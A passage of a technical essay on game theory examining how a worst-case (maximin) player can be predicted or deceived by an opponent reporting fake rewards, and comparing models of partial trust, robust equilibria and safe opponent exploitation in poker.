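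In the two-step game, the second step is the running game itself, with values of 1/2 for the uninformed player and 3 for the informed one. Adding these to the row for U gives the table for the first step:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1/2, 8 | 3/2, 3 |
| **D** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the uninformed player plays U with probability *p*, it expects 1 − *p*/2 against L and 3*p*/2 against R. These are equal at *p* = 1/2, which guarantees it 0.75. Against this strategy, the informed player gets 4.5 from L and 1.5 from R, so it plays L again. The 4.5 consists of 3 from the first step and an even chance of another 3 from the second. The informed player's security value in the two-step game is still 1, because the uninformed player could end the game at once by choosing D, leaving the informed player with 1.

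The procedure resembles an older algorithm for finding equilibria in such games, which Kearns, Mansour and Singh describe in *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* (2013, first presented in 2000). Their algorithm also works backwards and builds a table for each state, but it needs a rule for choosing among equilibria when a table has several, because different choices can lead to different payoffs at earlier steps. McMahan and colleagues don't need such a rule, because each table has only one worst-case value for each player, even if several strategies achieve it.

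Suppose both players in the two-step game know and believe all the rewards. At the second step they play D and L and get 1 each. At the first step, the informed player prefers L whatever the uninformed player does. The uninformed player expects 1 from either row, because D gives it 1 immediately and U gives it 0 now and 1 later. The informed player gets 1 if the uninformed player chooses D and 6 if it chooses U. So honest play gives the uninformed player 1 but doesn't determine the informed player's payoff. The maximin player loses 0.25 compared with honest play, while the informed player's 4.5 may be more or less than it would have got from an honest opponent.

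The proof for Markov games has a gap. McMahan and colleagues define the maximin policies as those with the best worst case for the whole game, but their proof assumes that these policies play a maximin strategy in every state. They need not, because a player can play badly in a state that the worst case never reaches without making its worst case any worse. Suppose the informed player first decides whether to stop or continue. Stopping gives 0 to the uninformed player and 2 to the informed player, and continuing leads to the running game. The uninformed player's worst case is 0 however it plans to play the running game, because the informed player might stop. Every plan is therefore maximin by the paper's definition, including the plan to play D.

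The backward calculation assumes that the uninformed player would toss a coin in the running game, which implies that the informed player should continue and collect 3. If the uninformed player plays D instead, continuing earns at most 1, and the informed player should have taken the 2. This problem doesn't arise if the uninformed player keeps playing maximin from whatever state it reaches. A player who computes its policy backwards with the same linear programs, which is the natural method, will do this, but the theorem holds only with this behavior as an assumption.

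The method also needs a last step to start from. Kearns and colleagues give an example of a general-sum game that goes on forever, with later payoffs discounted, in which the corresponding procedure for finding equilibria fails to converge. Shapley had proved that it converges in zero-sum games. McMahan and colleagues make no claim about games without a last step.

### When does the prediction pay?

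McMahan and colleagues claim that an attacker who predicts the victim does better than with an ordinary security strategy, but their argument shows only that the attacker can't do worse. An informed player who looks only at strategies in *M* takes its worst case over a smaller set. The lowest payoff in that set can't be below the lowest in the larger one, but the two may be equal.

If the corners of *M*, the set of the uninformed player's maximin strategies, are treated as that player's only pure strategies, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the informed player's guaranteed payoff equals the lowest cap that any maximin strategy puts on it. If the uninformed player could use all its strategies, the lowest cap would be the informed player's security value *v*₂. The informed player is therefore guaranteed more than *v*₂ exactly when no maximin strategy of the uninformed player holds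 it to *v*₂.

In a zero-sum game, every maximin strategy holds the opponent to its security value, so the informed player gains nothing. The informed player also gains nothing if every strategy of the uninformed player is a maximin strategy, for example when the uninformed player gets the same payoff in every cell. Knowing that the uninformed player will choose from *M* then rules out none of its strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, the informed player gains nothing even though the players' interests partly agree and the prediction is perfect, because testifying secures a payoff of 1 and also holds the other suspect to 1.

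In the running game, only D holds the informed player to 1, and the maximin player chooses D just half the time, which raises the informed player's payoff from 1 to 3. This gain comes from the maximin player's caution, not from the informed player's superior information. L is strictly dominant for the informed player, who would choose it without knowing anything about the uninformed player's payoffs or reasoning, so being able to predict that caution adds nothing.

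A small change makes the prediction useful. Suppose the informed player gets 2 instead of 0 when the uninformed player chooses D and it chooses R:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

Now neither column is dominant. The informed player's maximin strategy plays L a third of the time and guarantees 5/3, which is also what it earns against a coin toss. If the informed player predicts the coin toss, it always plays L and gets 3, which is 4/3 more.

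The uninformed player gets 1/2 either way. It also gets 1/2 in the only Nash equilibrium of this game, in which it plays U a sixth of the time, the informed player plays L half the time, and the informed player gets 5/3. So the prediction earns the informed player something in this game, but the maximin player loses nothing compared with honest play. In the running game, the maximin player loses half its honest payoff, but the prediction earns nothing. Two examples don't make a rule, but they show that the informed player's profit from its knowledge and the maximin player's loss from its caution are separate quantities. (Aumann's game resembles the altered game in this respect.)

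Being predicted can even help the maximin player, as in two of the earlier examples. Hargreaves Heap and Seven give another, in which each player has three actions and uses only pure strategies. Both players get 5 in equilibrium. An opponent who foresees the maximin action chooses a reply that gives it 7 and the maximin player 8. This still counts as exploitation by the definitions used here. The opponent gets more than the 4 it could secure (sense (c)), and the maximin player could have got 9 by switching to another action (sense (b)). But few people would call the maximin player a victim, since it gets more than its opponent and more than it would in equilibrium.

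The maximin guarantee always rules out exploitation in sense (a), and exploitation in sense (b) may not occur either. In the game with the line segment, the informed player gets at least 3 by playing L, but the uninformed player gets 1 against L whatever it does, so it couldn't have done better against this opponent.

### What the informed player has to know

The method requires the informed player to know the uninformed player's payoffs and belief set, and to know that the uninformed player maximises its worst-case payoff. In a Markov game, the informed player must also know how the players' actions affect the next state. McMahan and colleagues assume all of this, and they make the belief set common knowledge, so that each player knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

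The assumption that the attacker knows the victim's payoffs is hard to reconcile with their argument that an attacker can lie about its preferences because preferences are usually private. If so, the victim's preferences are probably private too, and the attacker may not be able to write down the victim's linear program. The assumption is more plausible when one side's interests are well known, for example when a large company with published accounts negotiates with a small private one.

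An informed player that acts on a wrong prediction can earn less than it could have guaranteed itself. In the altered running game, it gives up a guaranteed 5/3 by always playing L. If the uninformed player has learned the true rewards and chooses D, the informed player gets only 1. The original game doesn't carry this risk, because L is dominant there and earns at least 1.

A maximin player ignores reports about its rewards, so a better-informed opponent doesn't need to know which reports the player has heard. Complete distrust therefore makes the opponent's task easier in this respect, even though it prevents attacks that work through fake rewards.

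How much an informed opponent would typically gain is an open question. McMahan and colleagues prove that the opponent can compute its reply quickly, but that reply may earn no more than the security value. Their paper contains no experiments and no estimate of the gain across games. In an appendix, Hargreaves Heap and Seven compare maximin with equilibrium play across all symmetric games in which each player has three actions and payoffs only rank the outcomes. They find that neither is better on balance, but they pair maximin players with each other, not with an opponent who has predicted their play.

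## The view that reported rewards deserve cautious trust

In the running game, a maximin player tosses a coin because its opponent might play R. But an opponent with the reported rewards would never play R, since L gives it a higher reward in either row. A player could therefore rule out R and still apply the worst-case rule. It would then play D, and if the report is true, it would get 1 instead of 1/2.

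### Belief sets

A player who reasons this way has a smaller belief set *B* than a maximin player. It chooses the strategy *x* that achieves

*v*(*B*) = max over *x* of min over *y* in *B* of *u*₁(*x*, *y*).

McMahan and colleagues consider belief sets that contain only the strategies that make sense for an opponent with the reported rewards, such as those that belong to some Nash equilibrium of the reported game. These sets fall between that of a naive player, who is sure the opponent will use one particular strategy, and that of a maximin player, who treats every strategy as possible.

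| Belief set in the running game | Best strategy | *v*(*B*) |
|---|---|---|
| L only | D | 1 |
| L at least three quarters of the time | D | 3/4 |
| Every mixture of L and R | Coin toss | 1/2 |
| R only | U | 1 |

Leaving strategies out of *B* never lowers *v*(*B*), because the minimum over a smaller set can't be lower. But *v*(*B*) is guaranteed only if the opponent's actual strategy is in *B*. For example, a player who is sure the opponent will play R gets 0 if the opponent plays L.

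### Rational maximin

Mass (2020), in *Strategies under Strategic Uncertainty*, proposes a rule for choosing the belief set. The player first assumes that everyone is rational, that everyone knows this, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. It then repeatedly removes every action that isn't a best reply to anything that remains, until there is nothing left to remove. The remaining strategies are called rationalizable, and the player applies maximin against those strategies only. Mass calls this the rational maximin criterion.

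In one of her examples, a sender leaves a parcel at A, B or C, and a receiver sends one or two drivers to look for it. Both get 10 if a driver finds the parcel, and each driver costs the receiver 1 for A or B but 12 for C. Under plain maximin, the receiver sends one driver, to A or B, because a second would be wasted if the parcel were at C. This guarantees only −1. But the receiver would never pay 12 to collect something worth 10, and a sender who realises this won't use C. Once C is ruled out, the receiver can send drivers to both A and B and be sure of getting 8.

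In another example, the criterion changes the row player's choice in this game:

| | Z | Y | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 0, 9 | 10, 10 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 5, 9 | 15, 1 |
| **C** | 4, 0 | 4, 9 | 14, 1 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 6, 9 | 11, 10 |

The maximin strategy is C, which guarantees 4. C's only advantage is that it gives the row player something against Z, which the column player would never choose because Y always gives them 9. With Z ruled out, B beats C in both remaining columns, so Mass concludes that the row player should choose B, which guarantees 5 against X and Y. With the payoffs as printed, D guarantees 6 against the same two columns. A column player who foresees D chooses X, which gives the row player 11, so being predicted does not hurt the row player here. Mass also lists A against X as an equilibrium, but the row player does better against X with B.

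Mass also applies the criterion to first-price auctions. Two bidders each value an item at 0 with probability *p* and at 1 otherwise. Each knows its own valuation and the probabilities, and ties go to the bidder with the higher valuation. Bidding above one's valuation is not rationalizable, so a bidder with valuation 1 can bid nothing and still win whenever the rival's valuation is 0, for an expected payoff of at least *p*. It has no reason to bid more than 1 − *p*, because even a certain win at a higher price would leave it with less than *p*.

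The worst case is thus a rival that bids 1 − *p* whenever its valuation is 1. Outbidding this rival would leave the bidder slightly less than *p*, so the rational maximin bid is zero, which secures *p*, the same as the bidder's expected payoff in equilibrium. Plain maximin secures nothing, because a rival might bid 1 whatever its valuation. If the bidder bids zero, an informed rival with valuation 1 can offer the smallest possible amount and keep almost the whole 1, instead of the *p* it would expect in equilibrium. The rival gains at the seller's expense, since the cautious bidder still gets *p*.

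Rationality sometimes rules out too few strategies to help. In a model of trade in which a buyer and a seller name prices at the same time, Mass finds that so many strategies are rationalizable that each side's worst-case expected gain is zero. The criterion also fails in Ismail's game with the action trick, where a plain maximin player gives up 3 to avoid losing *ε*. Trick is a best reply to itself, because any other action would lose *ε* against it. Trick is therefore rationalizable, so the rational maximin player also gives up the 3.

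### Robust games and errors in the rewards

Mass's player knows what its opponent wants but is unsure what it will do. In *Robust Game Theory* (2006), Aghassi and Bertsimas studied players who are unsure of the payoffs themselves. Harsanyi had earlier treated an unknown payoff matrix as a random draw from a distribution that both players know. As *Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (2015) explains, Aghassi and Bertsimas dropped the distribution and assumed only that the players know a set containing the true matrix. In their equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies under the worst payoffs in the set.

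The result depends heavily on the set of reward functions that the uninformed player considers possible for its opponent. If the set in the running game contains one function that makes L dominant and another that makes R dominant, the opponent could play either, and planning for the worst case leads the uninformed player back to the coin toss. If L is dominant under every reward function in the set, the uninformed player chooses D, even if it doesn't know whether its opponent gets 5 or 500 from a wrong guess.

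But the player needs some basis for choosing the set. McMahan and colleagues adopt the worst-case reasoning of robust games but say the equilibrium doesn't apply to their victim, who knows nothing concrete about the attacker's true rewards.

One way to build the set is to assume that the reports are nearly right. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *A Computational Characterization of Multiagent Games with Fallacious Rewards*, call an equilibrium *ε*-robust if it remains an equilibrium whenever each reward in the table changes by at most *ε*. They prove that such an equilibrium must consist of pure strategies, and that each player's action must beat its alternatives by at least 2*ε*, because errors can lower one reward and raise another by *ε* each. Few equilibria are this robust. In one of their games, both players get 10 in the only equilibrium, but errors of at most 2 produce a table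 whose only equilibrium gives both −10.

The honest equilibrium of the running game is robust for *ε* up to 1/2. This protects the players from small mistakes, but a liar can choose the size of the error. To make R look dominant, the informed player has to hide L's advantage of 5 in the top row. This requires misstating at least one reward by more than 2.5, which the game allows.

### The attack through fake rewards

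Suppose the informed player in the running game reports that its reward is always 1 for R and 0 for L. A rational maximin player keeps only R in its belief set and plays U. A player who considers only Nash equilibria does the same. The informed player then plays L and gets 5, while the uninformed player gets 0.

This is exploitation in sense (a), the kind that maximin always prevents, because the uninformed player gets less than its security value of 1/2. The worst-case rule gives no protection once the belief set has shrunk to one strategy, so a cautious player who accepts the report behaves exactly like a naive one.

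Procaccia and Rosenschein described the same trick seventeen years before McMahan and colleagues did. In their example, the informed player picks the row and the other player picks the column:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **D** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

D is dominant for the informed player, and honest play leads to D and L, where each player gets 1. If the informed player instead reports that D pays it −1 in both columns, the other player expects U and answers with R. The informed player then plays D and gets 2, while the other player gets 0. The deceived player's four payoffs are the same as in the running game.

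A lie can only make the other player choose an action that is a best reply to some mixed strategy of the manipulator. Procaccia and Rosenschein use this to test whether a lie can get the manipulator a payoff above *k* in a two-player game. They look for a cell where the manipulator's payoff exceeds *k* and the other player's action meets this condition. If there is one, the manipulator can report that it is indifferent between all outcomes. Under that report, every strategy is a best reply for the manipulator, including the one to which the other player's action is a best reply.

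Reporting indifference creates many equilibria, and the other player may aim at a different one from the one the manipulator wants. In the running game, a cautious player who hears that its opponent is indifferent has no reason to exclude either column and goes back to tossing a coin. Reporting a dominant action is more reliable because it leaves the other player only one strategy to expect. Procaccia and Rosenschein call a manipulation strong when the reported game has a unique equilibrium, as it does in their example.

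A computer can run the two-player test in polynomial time, but with three or more players the problem is NP-complete, so no known efficient method solves every case. The problem is harder because the manipulator must work out how the deceived players will respond to each other. In the proof, the manipulator has only one action, so it can influence the game only by lying. Procaccia and Rosenschein suggest that this difficulty may make manipulation less of a worry with more players, but they leave open how hard the problem is on average. Worst-case difficulty gives players little protection in a small or simple game.

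Believing a false report isn't always a mistake. Procaccia and Rosenschein also study lies that help both sides, as in this game, in which the informed player again picks the row:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 0, 0 | −1, 10 |
| **D** | 0, 10 | 9, 9 |

In the only equilibrium, the informed player chooses U, the column player chooses L, and each gets 1. The informed player would prefer D and R, but a column player who expects D chooses L to get 10. If the informed player pretends that M is dominant, the column player chooses R. The informed player then plays D, and both get 9. A column player who ignores the report and plays maximin chooses L with probability 10/11. The informed player's best reply is U, and each gets 10/11.

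### Searching for the best lie

The attacker can choose from infinitely many fake reward functions. McMahan and colleagues narrow the search by considering only those that make one policy strictly dominant, so that every alternative is worse by at least some margin *ι*. They assume that the victim believes the attacker will follow that policy, which is a mild form of the assumption that players are rational. Two reports with the same dominant policy then have the same effect, even if their rewards differ. Only a pure policy can be strictly dominant, so the attacker can search over pure policies and construct suitable rewards afterwards.

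In a one-step game, the informed player works out the other player's best replies to each of its columns, then its own best strategy against those replies, assuming the least favourable reply if there are several. In the running game, pretending to prefer L leads to D and a payoff of 1, while pretending to prefer R leads to U and a payoff of 5. Restricting the lies to dominant strategies can exclude better ones, because some actions are best replies only to a mixture. McMahan and colleagues note that the method can be extended to reports under which several columns are equally dominant.

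The formula for the fake rewards is simple. If *n* steps remain, counting the current one, the informed player claims a reward of

*ι* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

for the action that the fake policy prescribes in the current state, and 0 for any other action. In a one-step game this is just *ι*, and in a two-step game it is 3*ι* and then *ι*. A constant *ι* at every step would also work. The claimed reward doesn't depend on what the other player does, and every state offers the same future rewards, so a wrong action now can't bring anything extra later. A real liar might want something more plausible than a player who cares only about its own moves. McMahan and colleagues suggest using other reward-design methods when the report has to meet further conditions.

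The algorithm for Markov games works backwards from the last step, like the one for predicting a maximin player, but in each state it tries every action as the fake one and keeps the action that earns the informed player most. It then carries back to the previous step both what the informed player will really get and what the uninformed player believes it will get. With two actions, ten states and ten steps, the algorithm solves 400 linear programs.

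In the two-step version of the running game, in which choosing U leads to a second round, the informed player pretends to prefer R in the second round. It expects 5 there, while the uninformed player expects 1. Adding these to the row for U gives the first-round table, with the uninformed player's beliefs on the left of each cell:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 10 | 2, 5 |
| **D** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

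If the informed player pretends to prefer R here as well, the uninformed player chooses U and expects a total of 2. But the informed player plays L twice and gets 10, while the uninformed player gets 0. This works only if the uninformed player still believes the report after the first round, even though it has just seen the informed player choose an action that would be strictly worse for the informed player if the report were true.

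The algorithm also doesn't always find the best lie, although McMahan and colleagues claim that it finds the best one with a dominant policy. It picks the most profitable lie at each step without considering how that lie affects the uninformed player's earlier choices. Suppose D against L gives the uninformed player 3 instead of 1, and this player first chooses whether to enter the game. Staying out gives the uninformed player 2 and the informed player 0.

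Once the uninformed player has entered, the informed player gets 5 by pretending to prefer R and only 1 by telling the truth, so the algorithm chooses the lie. But the uninformed player hears the report before deciding whether to enter. It expects only 1 from a game against R, so it stays out, and the informed player gets 0. If the informed player had told the truth, the uninformed player would have expected 3 and entered, and the informed player would have got 1.

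### When does trust pay?

In the running game, a player who trusts reports gets 1 if they are true and 0 if they are false. A player who ignores them gets 1/2 on average either way.

| | True report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust the report** | 1 | 0 |
| **Ignore it and play maximin** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If reports are true with probability *t*, trust has an expected payoff of *t*, so it pays only when reports are true more than half the time. In general, if trust yields *a* after a true report and *b* after a false one, and distrust yields *v*₁ in both cases, trust pays when

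*t* > (*v*₁ − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

The threshold can be much lower than 1/2. If D against L gives the uninformed player a payoff of 99, maximin yields 0.99 and trusting a true report of L yields 99. Even if 98 reports in 100 are false and lead to a payoff of 0, trusting reports yields more on average than maximin.

The weak point of this calculation is that *t* depends on the opponent's incentives. The informed player in the running game gets 5 from a lie that the other player believes, and 1 from the truth. If it knows that the other player trusts reports, it will lie every time. A high *t* is plausible when the player meets many opponents who gain from being understood, such as drivers who want to agree on a side of the road. A record of honest reports from such opponents is weak evidence of how an opponent who profits when others guess wrong will behave.

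A compromise might seem sensible for a player who is unsure about *t*. Suppose the informed player reports a preference for R, and the uninformed player believes only that R has probability at least *r*. If the uninformed player plays U with probability *p*, it gets *p* when R is certain and *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) when R has probability exactly *r*. Its worst-case payoff is the smaller of the two.

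If *r* is below 1/2, the first amount rises with *p* and the second falls. They are equal at *p* = 1/2, so the player chooses U with probability 1/2, as it would without the report. If *r* is above 1/2, both amounts rise with *p*, so the player always chooses U. If *r* is exactly 1/2, any *p* of at least 1/2 is optimal. Partial trust therefore doesn't hedge in this game. Against a liar who plays L, a player with *r* = 0.49 gets 1/2, while a player with *r* = 0.51 gets 0, the same as a player who trusts the report completely.

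The same belief set appears in other models of partial trust. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) describes Ganzfried's safe equilibria (2023), in which a player expects its opponent to behave rationally with probability *r* and otherwise to do whatever hurts the player most. If the reported rewards make R dominant, the opponent plays R with probability at least *r*.

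Lanzetti and colleagues propose strategically robust equilibria, in which each player prepares for the worst strategy within a distance *ε* of the opponent's equilibrium strategy. The distance measures how much probability must move between actions, and how far, to turn one strategy into the other. Setting *ε* to 0 gives a Nash equilibrium, and making it large enough to include every opponent strategy gives maximin strategies. With only two columns, one unit apart, the strategies within *ε* of R are those that play R with probability at least 1 − *ε*, so the uninformed player again switches abruptly between U and the coin toss.

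In other games, an intermediate level of trust does lead to an intermediate choice. Lanzetti and colleagues describe a self-driving car approaching a family who may cross the road. In one Nash equilibrium, the car keeps its speed and the family waits, which is disastrous if the family crosses anyway. If both sides play maximin, the car stops and the family waits, so neither makes progress. For a suitable *ε*, the car slows down and the family waits.

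The running game has no counterpart to slowing down, but adding a row M can supply one. Suppose that M pays the uninformed player 0.4 against L and 0.9 against R. The player's behaviour now depends on *r* as follows:

| Belief about R | Strategy | Payoff if the report of R is false | Payoff if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* below 0.4 | D a third of the time, otherwise M | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| *r* between 0.4 and 0.8 | M | 0.4 | 0.9 |
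| *r* above 0.8 | U | 0 | 1 |

If reports are true half the time, M yields 0.65 on average, compared with 0.6 for maximin and 0.5 for full trust. So partial trust is useful when the player has an action that does fairly well whether or not the report is true.

Lanzetti and colleagues prove that their equilibria always exist in finite games and have no higher computational complexity than Nash equilibria. In their experiments, robustness often raises the payoffs of all players. But their model measures the distance *ε* from equilibrium play, and the player needs the opponent's rewards to work out what equilibrium play is. If those rewards are fake, the player protects itself against small deviations from a strategy that its opponent never intended to use.

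### Signals that the opponent can manipulate

A player may also have evidence that its opponent can influence but not fully control. Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak introduced a series of games about this in 2000, and *Application and Value of Deception* presents the solutions to these games. An attacker chooses one of two targets, and a defender divides three units between them. The attacker is the uninformed player because it doesn't know where the units are. Its loss is 0, *c*₁, *c*₂ or 1 when it meets zero, one, two or three units, and the defender gains what the attacker loses.

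Suppose *c*₁ = 0.4 and *c*₂ = 0.8. With no information, the attacker picks a target by a coin toss, the defender puts two units at one target and one at the other, and the expected loss is 0.6. If the defender may choose to reveal a unit and the attacker sees nothing else, the expected loss is still 0.6, and the attacker can ignore what it sees. The defender would reveal a unit at the weaker target if the attacker always avoided the target with the visible unit, and at the stronger target if the attacker always attacked it.

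A report about one's own rewards is a signal of this kind, because the informed player controls it completely. But the argument for ignoring it relies on the game being zero-sum. In Tennenholtz's voting game, two players get nothing unless they choose the same leader, so a player who ignores the other's announced preference loses useful information. In the running example, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, but the informed player always gains when the other guesses wrong. Its unsupported report therefore deserves no more trust than it would in a zero-sum game.

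The signal becomes useful when the attacker's sensors can detect hidden units. *Application and Value of Deception* calls sensors trustworthy if they are at least as likely to detect two hidden units as one unit that the defender has deliberately left visible. Suppose these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.5. The attacker should then trust the signal and strike where it detects nothing, tossing a coin if it detects units at both targets or neither. Even if the defender exposes the single unit as a decoy, the attacker chooses the weaker target 60% of the time, and its expected loss falls to 0.56.

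If the chance of detecting two hidden units drops to 0.4, the decoy is more visible than the real defence. An attacker that trusts the signal then attacks the stronger target 55% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.62. Ignoring the sensors reduces the expected loss to 0.6. Attacking the target where a unit is detected doesn't help the attacker, because the defender can leave the decoy hidden just often enough to make detection equally likely at both targets.

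Even an untrustworthy signal is worth some attention when lying puts the sender at a disadvantage. Suppose that *c*₁ = 0.2 and *c*₂ = 0.5, so two units offer little protection. The defender would rather keep all three together, but then it has no spare unit to use as a decoy. Suppose also that the sensors detect three hidden units with probability 0.8 and otherwise have the same weaknesses as before. The attacker then trusts the signal about 36% of the time and ignores it the rest of the time. This lowers its expected loss from 0.5 to about 0.36, because the defender must either risk detection or divide its units in a way it would otherwise avoid.

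## The view that the opponent should be modelled from its behaviour

In the running game, an informed player loses nothing by announcing a preference for R, but playing R against a coin toss earns it 0 per round instead of 3. If the two players meet repeatedly and the uninformed player sees which column the informed player chose each time, it can ignore the reports and count the columns played. After twenty rounds of L, it has reason to favour D.

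Suppose the distrustful player plays U with probability 1/2 − *d*. Its expected payoff is then 1/2 + *d* against L and 1/2 − *d* against R, so its guaranteed payoff falls by *d*. The informed player's payoff from L falls to 3 − 4*d*.

| *d* | Guarantee | Payoff against L | Informed player's payoff from L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin toss) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 |
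| 0.5 (always D) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The uninformed player can do this without knowing the informed player's rewards. If L occurs in a share *f* of the rounds, the deviation adds *d*(2*f* − 1) per round on average, so the player gains whenever L is more common than R. But *f* is the share in future rounds, and the player has seen only past ones.

### Best responses to a model are brittle

The boldest choice is *d* = 1/2, the best response to a model in which the opponent always plays L. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, tested such responses in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They typically watched a program play five million hands against an opponent that called or raised at random, counted the program's actions in each kind of situation, and computed a best response to those frequencies. The full game has about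 10¹⁸ states, so they computed the response in a smaller version that treats similar hands as the same.

They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750. Their reply to the program PsOpti4 won 137 from it, compared with a previous record of 75, but the same reply lost 129 on average over eight opponents. Another program, A60, was so weak that the reply designed for it won 2,170, yet the replies designed for the other six programs all lost to A60. A near-equilibrium strategy, which was not designed to exploit any opponent, beat A60 by 93.

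### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson and colleagues imagine a player who has studied an old version of a program and now faces a new one. The player expects the new version to play, say, 75% of hands as before and does not know how it will play the rest. The player can treat this as a modified game in which the opponent must follow the player's model of the old version with probability *p* and can otherwise play as it likes. The player's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response. With *p* = 0 it is an equilibrium strategy of the original game, and with *p* = 1 it is a best response to the model.

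The method has a useful property in zero-sum games. Let *x* be a restricted Nash response to the model *m*, and let *ε* be its exploitability, the amount by which its worst case falls short of the value *v*₁. The free part of the opponent holds *x* to exactly *v*₁ − *ε*, so *x* earns

*p* *u*₁(*x*, *m*) + (1 − *p*)(*v*₁ − *ε*).

Any other strategy *x*′ that risks no more than *ε* would earn at least *p* *u*₁(*x*′, *m*) + (1 − *p*)(*v*₁ − *ε*) against the same opponent. Since *x* is a best response to that opponent, *u*₁(*x*, *m*) can't be less than *u*₁(*x*′, *m*), provided *p* is above zero. So no strategy can do better against the model without taking a larger risk. In 2004, McCracken and Bowling had proposed searching for such strategies directly, but that was too slow for all but very simple games. By contrast, existing equilibrium solvers can handle the modified game.

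For the poker tests, Johanson and colleagues chose *p* separately for each opponent so that the exploitability came out near 100.

| Program that the reply targets | Best response against it | Restricted response against it | Near-equilibrium strategy against it | Best response, average over all eight | Restricted response, average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 | −129 | 43 |
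| PsOpti6 | 330 | 234 | 123 | −14 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 | −148 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 111 | 70 | 3 | 59 |
| S1399 | 118 | 112 | 68 | −11 | 58 |
| S2298 | 33 | 31 | 17 | 2 | 54 |

The best responses are approximate, so a restricted response can do better than a best response, as it does against S1239. The near-equilibrium strategy averaged 56, and four of the seven restricted responses beat that average even though each was designed for a single opponent.

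In a second test, an adaptive player switched between four such replies according to how well each was doing. It played 1,000-hand matches against two programs not used in its design. With restricted responses it won more than the near-equilibrium strategy did, but with plain best responses it did poorly. This test is more realistic than the first, although the adaptive player still started with replies built from millions of observed hands.

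Johanson and colleagues varied *p* and plotted how much each reply wins from the model against how much it could lose. The curves for PsOpti4 and A80 bend sharply, so a player can avoid most of the risk by giving up a little of the profit. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, found the same shape in Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game that researchers use for testing. Against one opponent that called too often, the restricted response with *p* = 1/2 achieved 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability.

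The running game has no such favourable trade-off, because each unit of extra payoff against L lowers the guarantee by one unit. A distrustful player can apply the method by assuming that the free part of the opponent wants to hurt it, which requires knowing only its own payoffs. With L as the model, playing U with probability 1/2 − *d* earns 1/2 + *d*(2*p* − 1). The player therefore plays U and D with equal probability if *p* is below 1/2 and always plays D if *p* is above 1/2. A partly trusting player switches just as abruptly when it hears a report.

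A third row can make the trade-off between the guarantee and the payoff against L nonlinear, just as row M gave a partly trusting player an intermediate choice. Suppose a row N mirrors M, giving 0.9 against L and 0.4 against R. Compared with maximin play, always playing N lowers the guarantee by 0.2 and raises the payoff against L by 0.3. Switching from N to D lowers the guarantee by another 0.4 and raises the payoff against L by only 0.1. Poker offers many such intermediate strategies because a player can adjust its betting slightly in many situations.

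Damer and Gini propose a related method for general-sum games that combines confidence in a prediction with a safety margin. Their strategies also aim to do well against an opponent who best-responds to them. But to predict such an opponent's replies, a player has to trust what it has heard about the opponent's rewards.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted Nash response can leave a player worse off than maximin would have. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, set a stricter limit for repeated zero-sum games, in which a player may risk only what the opponent's mistakes have already given it. The player keeps an allowance *k* that starts at zero. In each round, it considers every strategy whose worst case is at least *v*₁ − *k* and picks the one that does best against its model of the opponent. If it used strategy *x* and the opponent chose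 column *j*, the allowance becomes

*k* + *u*₁(*x*, *j*) − *v*₁.

The allowance can't become negative, because *u*₁(*x*, *j*) is at least *v*₁ − *k*. The allowance equals the player's total expected payoff so far minus what maximin would have guaranteed over the same rounds. The player's total expected payoff is therefore never less than that guarantee, however badly it has misjudged the opponent. The proof uses only the player's own payoffs, so the rule also works in general-sum games if the security value replaces the value of the game.

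The formula uses the expected payoff of the mixed strategy, and it would fail if the player counted its actual winnings. For example, suppose the running game is played for two rounds and the player tosses a coin in the first, which wins 1 half the time. If the player wins, treats the 1/2 above its expected payoff as winnings it can risk, and plays D in the second round, an opponent who expects this chooses R. The player's expected total is then 1 after a lucky first toss and 1/2 after an unlucky one, an average of 0.75. Tossing the coin in both rounds would have guaranteed an expected total of 1.

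The rule allows a deviation only after the opponent has played a gift, meaning a column against which some maximin strategy earns more than *v*₁. While the allowance is zero, the player can use only maximin strategies, and if none of them ever earns more than *v*₁, the allowance stays at zero. Calculating the allowance differently would not solve this problem. If the player deviates without having received a gift, the opponent can choose the column that hurts the player most. The opponent can then use its attack strategy to hold the player to *v*₁ in every remaining round, which leaves the total below the guarantee.

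In the running game, the only maximin strategy earns the same against both columns. Even if the informed player plays L a thousand times in a row, the uninformed player earns nothing extra that it could risk on a response, so under strict safety it can never respond. The same happens in rock-paper-scissors. An opponent who always plays rock is easy to beat, but a player who chooses at random earns no more against it than against any other opponent.

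This would change if the informed player made one real gift. Suppose the informed player has a third column, X, that gives the uninformed player 1 in either row, and plays it once by mistake. The coin toss earns 1 instead of 1/2, so the allowance rises to 1/2, just enough to cover the risk of playing D. If the informed player then returns to L, D earns 1 and the allowance rises again. The uninformed player can keep playing D for as long as the informed player plays L.

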